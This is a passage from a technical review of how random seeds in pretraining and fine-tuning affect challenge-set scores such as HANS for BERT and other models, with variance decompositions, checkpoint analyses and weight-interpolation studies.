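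The 5,000 examples in the heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap category are equivalent to at most about 14 independent ones. In the 100 BERT runs, mean accuracy on this category was 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. With that mean, the average variance of a single example cannot exceed 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by the variance in accuracy across runs, 0.12², gives about 14.

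Even weak links between examples can have this effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard formula from survey statistics to safety tests that reuse prompt templates. With m examples per template and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the variance of the average score is 3.4 times what it would be if the prompts were independent. The test is therefore only as precise as one with 29% as many independent prompts. HANS has 1,000 examples per template, so the same correlation would multiply the variance by about 101, and its 30,000 examples would be about as precise as 300 independent ones.

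### More examples or more runs

Generating more sentences from the same templates would barely reduce the variation in HANS scores. Doubling the set to 60,000 examples would halve the independent variance, but that variance is less than half a percent of the total, so the standard deviation would fall only from 1.510 to 1.508 points. Even with unlimited sentences, it would be about 1.507.

Adding runs reduces the variation much more than adding examples, because each run has its own seed. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of R runs has a standard deviation of s/√R, so four runs would lower the HANS figure to 0.76 points and ten runs would lower it to 0.48. On the negation set, unlimited examples of the same kind would lower the standard deviation only from 0.65 to 0.63, while four runs would lower it to 0.33.

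*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) also found that size alone doesn't make a test stable. It measured how much scores on general-purpose benchmarks move between checkpoints near the end of a training run. A set of more than 30,000 questions generated by a language model was noisier than 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. For some benchmarks, the gains from adding questions shrank after the first thousand. Similarity between questions may not be the cause of these results.

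### Swings during training

Scores on the less stable sets also vary a lot within a single run. Zhou and colleagues scored BERT at 117 checkpoints, one every 500 training steps. Its accuracy on MNLI and SNLI followed a smooth curve, but on HANS and numerical reasoning it rose and fell throughout training. On numerical reasoning, even neighbouring checkpoints could have very different scores. Some of the difference between finished runs therefore probably depends on whether training stopped when accuracy was high or low.

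Newer models also show a link between checkpoint swings and seed noise. Heineman and colleagues pretrained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores moved most over the final checkpoints of one run were generally those that varied most between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Comparing checkpoints takes less compute than training more models and can show which tests are noisy, but this correlation across benchmarks doesn't give the between-run standard deviation of a particular fine-tuned model on HANS.

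Researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ordinary validation data. This helps on a challenge set only if the two accuracies rise and fall together. For each run, Zhou and colleagues ranked the checkpoints by accuracy on each dataset and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings, then averaged over seeds. The rankings on the MNLI and SNLI development sets agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.95. They agreed much less with the rankings on the challenge sets, especially those for word overlap and numerical reasoning. The checkpoint that does best on MNLI may therefore do poorly on these tests.

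Zhou and colleagues then tried using the challenge sets themselves to choose checkpoints. For each set, they picked the BERT-base checkpoint that did best on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%. Both parts contain the same kinds of example, which should favor this method. The table compares it with the usual method of choosing by MNLI accuracy, again over ten runs.

| Test set | Mean, chosen on MNLI | Mean, chosen on challenge set | Standard deviation, chosen on MNLI | Standard deviation, chosen on challenge set |
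|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 55.5 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1 | 48.2 | 3.49 | 2.64 |

Average accuracy went up on all four sets, but across the twelve challenge sets, the spread fell on five and rose on seven. It tripled on word overlap. Unlucky stopping points can't fully explain the spread, because runs still differ when each one stops at a checkpoint that suits the test.

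### A defect of the tests or a real difference between models?

This spread may be an artifact of the test. HANS contains a thousand examples from each of 30 templates, so a slight change in a model might flip hundreds of nearly identical answers and make a trivial difference look large. Alternatively, as McCoy and colleagues believe, the runs may have learned to treat unfamiliar sentences differently, in ways that ordinary test data doesn't reveal.

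Zhou and colleagues attribute the variance to both the data and the models. The models have not learned the difficult constructions well enough to handle them consistently, and the similarity of the examples amplifies the inconsistency. Zhou and colleagues consider this an inevitable consequence of current datasets and models rather than a sign of careless design. They think the sets remain useful as long as researchers report several runs and both parts of the variance. In the longer term, they recommend building more varied tests.

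Fresh examples offer a way to test these readings. If a run scored well because its errors happened to miss the sentences in the test, it should lose its advantage on new sentences. If it has learned something different, it should keep it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proved that researchers can estimate this without collecting new examples. For a test set of N examples drawn at random from some larger population, an unbiased estimate of the variance in the runs' true accuracy on that population is

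N/(N − 1) × (total variance − independent variance)

The difference in brackets is Zhou and colleagues' covariance term, and the factor in front is almost exactly 1 for large sets. Their table therefore gives an estimated standard deviation of true accuracy for BERT-base of about 1.51 points on HANS sentences, 0.63 on negation examples and 0.16 on MNLI pairs.

Nearly all the variation on HANS would thus reappear on a new batch of sentences from the same templates. On MNLI, only about 44% of the variance would reappear (0.16² / 0.24²), so differences between runs there are largely luck. A BERT-base run that beats the average by half a point on the MNLI development set would probably beat it by only about 0.2 points on new pairs of the same kind.

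If final MNLI and HANS scores correlate weakly across runs, noise in the MNLI scores may be part of the reason. Statisticians can correct a correlation for noise using each measurement's reliability, the share of its variance that is not noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) advises making the correction only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and reporting when the data can't support one.

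Jordan's own experiments show a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data. In 60,000 runs of an image classifier, the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. For 1,000 classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary test photos and between 0.18 and 0.26 points on three sets that differed from the training data, including one of sketches.

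Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a small dataset for recognising paraphrases. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21 points. (BERT-large was much less stable in training, and most of its variation reflected differences in true accuracy.) So fine-tuning BERT-base doesn't inevitably produce models of different quality. For BERT-base, the large differences in true accuracy appear on data unlike the training set.

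### What the templates leave out

Jordan's formula shows that differences on HANS would carry over to new sentences from its templates. It doesn't show that they would carry over to other sentences where word overlap is misleading, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the 100 BERT runs, scores on all the lexical-overlap constructions except passives tended to rise and fall together. But in Jordan's image experiments, a run's score on one unfamiliar set hardly predicted its score on another. Most pairs of sets had an R² below 0.01, and the main exception, a pair that both contained many sketches, had an R² of only 0.14.

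More runs can't show whether such differences would hold on other questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which arises when a model's answers to a fixed set of questions vary, from data noise, which arises from the choice of questions. Training seeds contribute to prediction noise, so averaging over runs reduces it, but averaging doesn't reduce data noise. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another 52, and neither ever changes its answers. The gap would be the same every time the test was repeated, but it would be weak evidence that the second model is better, because the number correct typically varies by about five with the choice of questions.

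The size of the data noise on HANS depends on whether individual examples or whole constructions are treated as independent. Averaged over the 100 runs, accuracy on the five heuristic-inconsistent lexical-overlap constructions ranged from 1% to 45%. The standard error of the category's average is about 0.6 points if the 5,000 examples are treated as independent, but 8 points if the five constructions are treated as a sample from a larger family. McCoy and colleagues chose these constructions deliberately rather than at random, so the larger figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that testing 1,000 sentences per template provides little information about constructions outside the test.

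*evalci* (2026) presents a library that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related items instead of individual items. For HANS, each group would be the items built from one template.

### Seed noise in a 2026 reasoning model

Much larger models can show the same pattern. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and its average scores on a 1,000-item test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. The usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points.

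Scores on the logic problems varied most, at 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0. If the average weights the test's three subjects (mathematics, common sense and logic) equally, the drop of about 20 points on logic accounts for almost all of the average's fall in the second run. The possible answers are true, false and unknown, which closely match entailment, contradiction and neutral.

In one case, changing the seed cut the model's accuracy on "true" problems from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it started to answer "unknown" instead. Its accuracy on problems with the other two answers stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's preference between answers, not a loss of reasoning ability. Such a shift changes many answers together, the kind of covariance that Zhou and colleagues found in BERT. Three runs are too few to show how often such shifts occur.

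## Varying the pretraining seed as well

The BERT results so far all come from checkpoints that Google pretrained once, so we can't tell from them how much the pretraining seed matters. To measure that, researchers have to pretrain several copies of a model and fine-tune each copy several times. Few have done so, because pretraining takes much more compute than fine-tuning.

In existing studies, how much the pretraining seed matters depends heavily on the test. For BERT-large, it accounts for roughly half of the variance in accuracy on the negation set and about a sixth on HANS, though both figures are very uncertain.

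### Separating the two sources of variation

A nested design has several checkpoints that differ only in their pretraining seed, and each checkpoint has its own set of fine-tuning runs. The accuracy of run j from checkpoint i is then

aᵢⱼ = μ + Pᵢ + Fᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all possible seeds, Pᵢ is the amount by which checkpoint i raises or lowers all its runs, and Fᵢⱼ is the further effect of the fine-tuning seed. If these effects have variances σ_P² and σ_F², a run with new pretraining and fine-tuning seeds has variance σ_P² + σ_F². The pretraining seed's share of that variance is σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_F²).

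Suppose a researcher fine-tunes three checkpoints three times each and gets these invented accuracies, in percent:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Checkpoint B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Checkpoint C | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

The variance within each row, 100, estimates σ_F². The variance of the three means is also 100, but each mean comes from only three runs, so fine-tuning variation contributes 100/3, or about 33. Subtracting this leaves 67 for σ_P², so the pretraining share is 67/167, or 40%. Without this correction, the two seeds would appear to matter equally. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, applied the same correction to single test examples to avoid overstating the effect of the pretraining seed.

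The standard test for such data, a one-way analysis of variance, compares the same quantities. With n runs per checkpoint, its F statistic is

F = n × (variance of the checkpoint means) / (average variance within checkpoints)

In the example, F is 3 × 100 / 100 = 3. If the pretraining seed had no effect, F would be close to 1. More generally,

F ≈ 1 + n × σ_P² / σ_F²

which gives a pretraining share of about (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n). With F = 3 and n = 3, this is again 2/5, or 40%.

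F grows with the number of runs per checkpoint, but the share doesn't. With 20 runs per checkpoint, an F of 5 is strong evidence that the pretraining seed has some effect, yet the share is only 4/24, or a sixth.

### Five BERT-large checkpoints

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues pretrained BERT-large with five seeds and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times on MNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched MNLI data, but their accuracy on challenge sets depended on which checkpoint they came from. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that, like these, do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

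The F statistics below are from the study. The other columns are calculated from the formula above with n = 20, and the intervals assume that both effects are normally distributed.

| Test set | F | σ_P² / σ_F² | Pretraining share | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.62 | 0.93 | 48% | 22% to 89% |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 0.45 | 31% | 11% to 80% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.20 | 16% | 3% to 67% |
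| MNLI matched | 1.71 | 0.04 | 3% | 0% to 40% |

The caption to the original table inverts F, defining it as the variance within checkpoints divided by the variance between them. The table's p-values fit only the standard definition, in which a large F means a large pretraining effect.

The pretraining seed matters on all three challenge sets. Even for HANS, an F this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. But five checkpoints are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and the intervals overlap so widely that the true share could be higher on HANS than on negation. The MNLI result is compatible with no pretraining effect.

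The pretraining seed can also have a sizeable effect in percentage points when its share is low, if the fine-tuning seed has an even larger one. In Zhou and colleagues' ten runs of BERT-base, the standard deviation from fine-tuning was 0.65 points on negation, 0.90 on word overlap and 1.51 on HANS. Multiplying each by the square root of σ_P² / σ_F² for that test set gives a pretraining standard deviation of between 0.6 and 0.7 points on all three. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines two model sizes and two training sets, but it suggests that the share may be lower on HANS mainly because fine-tuning adds more variation there.

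Based on the shares in the table, varying both seeds would give a larger standard deviation than varying the fine-tuning seed alone, by about 39% on negation, 20% on word overlap and 9% on HANS.

D'Amour and colleagues also ranked the runs by accuracy on each test set. The rankings on the challenge sets correlated only weakly with the ranking on matched MNLI data. Noise in the MNLI scores is probably part of the reason, since they all lie within one point of each other.

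### Twenty-five BERT-base checkpoints

A more precise estimate requires more checkpoints. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised processors. They released all 25 checkpoints, so other researchers only have to do the fine-tuning.

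These checkpoints were trained for two million steps, twice as many as the one Google released in 2018. Sellam and colleagues first tried one million, but those models did worse than Google's on several tasks, including MNLI. Google's model is still more accurate than all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and scores lower than all of them at finding answers in a text. The 25 checkpoints show how much the pretraining seed can matter for a model of this kind, but they can't show whether the checkpoint used for the 100 runs was typical.

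Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on MNLI and measured how often pairs of models agreed. The fine-tuning seeds differed in every pair.

| Test set | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, heuristic-inconsistent half | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The MNLI figure for models with the same pretraining seed is close to the 93.1% that McCoy and colleagues found among their 100 runs.

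Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint disagree on 6.4% of MNLI examples and 11.7% of examples in the heuristic-inconsistent half of HANS. For models from different checkpoints, these rates rise to 9.9% and 18.1%, so changing the pretraining seed adds 3.5 points of disagreement on MNLI and 6.4 on HANS. Sellam and colleagues conclude that pretraining seeds matter more on unfamiliar data. That is true in absolute terms, but the effect of fine-tuning seeds grows in the same proportion. On both datasets, fine-tuning alone produces about 65% of the disagreement between models from different checkpoints, and pretraining adds the other 35%.

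Accuracy on the heuristic-inconsistent half varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Some of that range must come from fine-tuning, because each checkpoint had only five runs. In the 100 runs from Google's checkpoint, the standard deviations of the three categories imply a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points for this half as a whole. With that spread, the averages of 25 sets of five runs would typically cover a range of 8 to 10 points even if pretraining made no difference. If the 20 points describe differences between checkpoint averages, chance variation in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the whole range.

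### Single answers and total scores

Zhong and colleagues pretrained BERT models in five sizes, with ten pretraining seeds per size, and fine-tuned each model five times. On ordinary test examples from MNLI and two other datasets, the fine-tuning seed contributed two to eight times as much as the pretraining seed to the variance in whether a model gets a particular example right.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment with BERT-base on MNLI, the fine-tuning variance was 0.043 and the pretraining variance 0.010, so the pretraining share was about a fifth, compared with 35% for the MultiBERTs. When both seeds differed, Zhong and colleagues' models disagreed with each other about as often as the MultiBERTs did (10.6% of examples against 9.9%), but models from the same checkpoint disagreed more often than in the MultiBERTs (8.5% against 6.4%). Pretraining also differed, since Zhong and colleagues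 shortened the training sequences from 512 word pieces to 128 to save money. The pretraining share therefore depends on the training setup, and noisier fine-tuning would lower it even with the same checkpoints.

The shares for single answers also don't apply to total scores. A new fine-tuning seed changed 8.5% of BERT-base's MNLI predictions, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over the 50 runs because most of the changes cancelled out. A total score changes much only when many answers change in the same direction, as they do on HANS.

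The pretraining seed accounts for about a seventh of the variance in BERT-large's individual answers on MNLI, but about half of the variance in its total score on the negation set. This may be because fine-tuning seeds change many scattered answers, while pretraining seeds change fewer answers but tend to change them together. Differences between the two test sets could also explain the gap.

### A gender-bias test where pretraining dominates

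Sellam and colleagues' main example is a test of coreference, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. It uses the Winogender dataset, which has 720 sentences built from templates about 60 occupations. A model is biased if it tends to link "she" with mostly female occupations and "he" with mostly male ones. The bias score is the correlation between the model's pronoun preference for each occupation and US employment statistics, so 0 means no bias.

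They trained five coreference models on each of the 25 checkpoints. Average accuracy was 62.6%, with a spread of only 1.2 points across pretraining seeds, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

To check whether the coreference training alone could produce this range, they averaged the five scores for each checkpoint. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 for the averages of random sets of five runs drawn regardless of checkpoint. If σ_P² is the variance from pretraining and σ_F² the variance from fine-tuning, a checkpoint's average has variance σ_P² + σ_F²/5, while a random set's average has variance (σ_P² + σ_F²)/5. Solving these equations, and allowing for rounding in the two standard deviations, shows that pretraining accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance and could account for close to 100%.

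The experiment's design partly explains this high share. Sellam and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained only a small two-layer network on top, so the second seed could change much less than in MNLI fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model. The result shows that checkpoints can differ greatly in a property that accuracy doesn't measure, but it is a poor guide to the pretraining share on HANS.

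Some of the apparent differences between checkpoints were also due to chance, because each checkpoint had only five runs. When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more coreference models from each of five checkpoints, four of the checkpoints were more alike than they had first seemed. The fifth remained clearly different, with an average bias of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for one of the others.

Such differences can mislead anyone who tests a remedy on one checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Average bias fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before the remedy and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Someone who compared one untreated checkpoint with a treated version of another could easily have concluded that the remedy increased bias. Sellam and colleagues avoided this by comparing each checkpoint with its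 own treated version.

### 278 small models

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random differences in initial weights or data order during pretraining can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Small gains from a new architecture can therefore be due to chance. The models were not fine-tuned, so these results don't help separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

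The largest nested experiment uses much smaller models. Yang and Park pretrained their 278 six-layer networks on an artificial geometry task, changing only the initial weights and data order. The training data are statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. Each city appears only as an ID number, so a network can learn the map only from the statements.

Fine-tuning then teaches the new task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Held-out examples of this kind measure in-distribution accuracy, as the matched development set does for MNLI. To test generalisation, Yang and Park used examples that mix cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere.

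The models ended pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, and after fine-tuning their median in-distribution accuracy was 0.89. Yet their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 0.205, and 216 of the 278 models did not.

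Small differences in pretraining loss don't explain the range. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models again, each from the point in pretraining where its loss first reached 0.96, and accuracy on the mixed examples still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Pretraining loss was also of little use for choosing a model, since the 27 models with the lowest final loss included only two of the 15 that generalised best.

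Good results seem to depend on a particular combination of initial weights and data order. Yang and Park combined the initial weights of each of ten models with the data order of each, giving 100 combinations. A model's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. They trained each combination only once, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall range.

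### How much of the variance comes from pretraining

Yang and Park sorted the models into four groups by how well they generalised, then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each. The table shows accuracy on the mixed examples.

| Group | Lowest run | Median run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Good | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Boundary | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
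| Boundary | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Boundary | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bad | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance in this grid, but Yang and Park chose the seven models to cover all four groups, which inflates that share. The super and good groups make up 5% of the 278 models but two of these seven, so the chosen models differ more than seven random ones typically would.

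Yang and Park therefore repeated the analysis with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds for each. The pretraining share fell to 73.6%, which is the better estimate and far more precise than those from five BERT-large checkpoints. The same method gives it a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 82%, compared with 3% to 67% for HANS.

### Boundary models and the HANS results

A share of 74% seems hard to reconcile with the 100 BERT runs, which all came from one checkpoint and still ranged from 5% to 55% on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap. The boundary models may explain this. One of them scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the fine-tuning seed, so it could look like a complete failure or almost like a good model. The bad models failed with every seed, and the good model never scored below 0.31.

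Google's BERT-base checkpoint may be a boundary model for lexical overlap. The experiment with a few hundred extra training examples suggested that the checkpoint already represents who does what to whom, but that ordinary MNLI training does little to encourage the use of this information. Small differences between fine-tuning runs could then determine the outcome. On passives, the same checkpoint looks more like a bad model, since no run scored above 4%. RoBERTa-base looks more like a good model, averaging 91% on subject-object swaps with a standard deviation of 6 points.

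This is an analogy between very different tasks, and part of the pattern is a floor effect among the bad models. A floor effect can't explain the narrow range of the good model, which scored around 0.34 with every seed, but the table has only one such model. To test the idea on BERT, researchers would need many fine-tuning runs from each of many checkpoints. The MultiBERTs experiment has five runs per checkpoint, which give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs from the same checkpoint.

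If the idea is right, a single estimate of pretraining's share of the variance on HANS is an average that may describe few checkpoints well. The formula for that share assumes that fine-tuning adds the same variance to every checkpoint. In Yang and Park's grid, however, the range was more than six times as wide for one boundary model as for one of the bad models.

### Copying what a good model learned

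Yang and Park also tested why some pretrained models generalise better. They suspected that the cause was the vectors the network computes to represent the cities. In a separate set of models, they added each city's true coordinates to these vectors throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so the improvement came from the correct coordinates rather than from the extra input.

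They then tried to transfer a representation from a super model (the teacher) to two bad ones. They continued pretraining each bad model with an extra penalty

L = ‖h₅(x) − h₅ᵗ(x)‖²

where h₅(x) is the model's own vector after the fifth layer for input x, and h₅ᵗ(x) is the teacher's. They kept the penalty during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and 0.27 in the other. When they trained the bad models to imitate the teacher's outputs instead, both stayed at 0.07, even though their predictions came to match the teacher's more closely. A model's outputs on pretraining text therefore reveal little about how well it will generalise after fine-tuning.

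Part of this result also holds for real language models. Pythia is a family of public models, and its versions with 160 million and 410 million weights each come in ten copies with different pretraining seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned these copies on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether each copy could name the country for people whose two facts it had seen only separately. Across the ten copies, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller version and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. Because each copy was fine-tuned only once, these ranges don't show how much of the variation came from the pretraining seed and how much from the fine-tuning seed.

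Copying a strong model's representation helped here too. The weakest of the smaller models averaged 0.22 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 when Yang and Park pulled its tenth layer (of 12) towards that of a stronger copy. As a control, they pulled the same layer towards the model's own original state, and it averaged 0.26. In the larger version, copying deep layers beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying the second layer of the smaller version did no better than the control.

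## Why runs with equal accuracy learn different rules

The main explanation is that many different rules fit MNLI almost equally well, and chance events during training determine which one a run learns. The clearest support comes from small artificial tasks, where researchers control exactly which rules fit the data. The evidence from BERT is weaker. The 100 runs fall into two groups with weights in different regions, but this grouping accounts for only about 30% of the variance in their lexical-overlap scores.

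### Rules that fit the data almost equally well

Suppose two models follow different rules, f and g. On examples drawn in the same way as the training data, their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of examples on which they give different answers:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

Counterexamples to the lexical-overlap heuristic are so rare in MNLI that a model gains less than 0.1 points of accuracy by getting them all right, but they make up half of HANS.

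McCoy and colleagues explained this in terms of the loss, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit the training labels. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss until it reaches a local minimum, where any small change would raise it again. They suspected that training can end at different, equally good local minima, and that the seed determines essentially arbitrarily which one a run reaches. As remedies, they proposed models with a stronger built-in preference for some rules or training data that cover more constructions.

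If these explanations are right, runs that follow different rules should lie in different regions of low loss. Deliberately ambiguous training data should also produce large differences between runs, and adding examples that resolve the ambiguity should reduce those differences.

### Mixing the weights of two runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such regions among the 100 BERT runs. They mixed the weights of two runs, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

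θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

With α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two runs. They moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth and measured each mixture's loss on 512 MNLI development examples. If the loss stays low all the way, the two runs lie in the same basin, or region of low loss. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier at α is

B(α) = L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

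where L is the loss. For example, if two runs each have a loss of 0.4 and their average has a loss of 0.7, the barrier at the midpoint is 0.3.

Comparing a mixture only with the two original runs can miss a barrier. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line between the runs is 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. The loss at the midpoint is no higher than at the ends, but it is 0.10 higher than at the points on either side. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, which they call the convexity gap.

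The five runs with the highest scores on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap examples were well connected to each other, and so were the five runs with the lowest scores. But lines from one set to the other tended to cross a barrier in the MNLI loss, even though the runs at both ends fit MNLI well.

If two networks do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, averaging them combines unrelated neurons and can produce a misleading barrier. Juneja and colleagues checked for this with an alignment method and found no reordering.

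### Two groups among the 100 BERT runs

They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of runs and used a clustering algorithm to divide the runs into two groups. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 88 | 12 |
| Heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| MNLI matched | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |

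The larger group does not avoid all shortcuts. Its runs tend to do worse than the smaller group's on heuristic-inconsistent constituent examples, such as the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The artist slept". A model has to recognise complete grammatical units to use the constituent heuristic, so Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as aware of syntax and the smaller group as treating a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

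The groups explain only part of the spread on lexical overlap. The 20.5-point difference between their means accounts for about 44 (0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5²) of a total variance of about 144 (12²). Most of the variance is among the 88 runs in the larger group. No run in the smaller group scored above about 16%, but if scores in the larger group follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its runs also scored below that.

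A run's exact position between the two groups is more informative than which group it belongs to. In a repeat with 256 examples, position had a correlation of −0.65 with lexical-overlap accuracy, or 42% of the variance. The correlation was stronger with the full 512 examples.

The groups also differ by half a point on MNLI, or about 50 development examples. Only six or seven examples in that set are likely to contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic, so the groups must also differ on other kinds of examples. Juneja and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 runs trained to recognise duplicate questions. Ordinary test data separated those two groups more clearly than a challenge set with reordered words, on which they differed by only 1.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that the challenge set may not capture the real difference between the groups.

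The barriers exist only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two groups of BERT runs. Along these paths, the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant while the HANS loss rose and fell. This is direct evidence for the main explanation, that models can fit MNLI equally well and still behave very differently on HANS.

Runs can differ without falling into separate basins. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among RoBERTa runs, but Diender's 30 RoBERTa runs varied by 5 to 10 points on the lexical-overlap subcases.

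More training is unlikely to bring all runs into the same group. In the duplicate-question experiment, some low-scoring runs near the boundary between the two groups moved towards the larger group as training continued, but runs near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre.

### Differences in the last layers

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tested where in the network the BERT runs differ. They used model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the remaining layers of another. If f and g are two runs, the stitched network is

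g₍>l₎(f₍≤l₎(x))

Here f processes the input x through layer l, and g's later layers process the result. If the stitched network is still accurate, g's later layers can use what f's earlier layers produce. Researchers often add a small trainable layer between the two parts, but Brown and colleagues connected the runs directly because all of them were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

Researchers took the ten best and ten worst runs on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap examples and stitched them in pairs, joining the first layers of one run to the remaining layers of another. MNLI accuracy barely fell for any pair when the join was in the early layers. When the first run supplied more than nine of BERT-base's 12 layers, accuracy dropped significantly for pairs that mixed a top-ten run with a bottom-ten run, but still barely fell for pairs from the same group.

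Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build similar, generally useful features in their early layers and differ only in the layers near the end. This fits the earlier suggestion that the checkpoint already represents who does what to whom, and that runs differ in how much they use that information. But the early layers may match only because fine-tuning changes them less. The comparison also leaves out the 80 runs in the middle, so it can't show whether the difference is gradual or abrupt.

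### Training data built to be ambiguous

Inspecting BERT can't show what would have happened with different training data. Three studies from 2018 trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on artificial tasks with some cases deliberately left out. These networks had no pretraining, so the seed could affect all their weights.

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, used a symbol-rewriting task. Each of 40 input symbols has its own set of output symbols, and the network must replace each input symbol with three from its set. The training inputs had five to ten symbols and no repeats, so they did not show how to treat repeated symbols or other lengths. The table shows accuracy in percent over 50 seeds, followed by two of those runs.

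| | Like training data | Repeated symbols | 1–4 symbols | 11–15 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.9 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 32.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 20.6 |
| Seed 5740 | 99.9 | 45.7 | 56.6 | 97.6 |
| Seed 28897 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 47.4 | 1.4 |

Runs that did well on repeated symbols tended to do badly on long inputs (the two accuracies had a correlation of −0.71), so the runs did not simply range from good to bad. No seed averaged more than 79.5% over the three unfamiliar sets. The runs varied this way even though Weber and colleagues had chosen the learning rate and dropout using inputs with repeated symbols and unfamiliar lengths.

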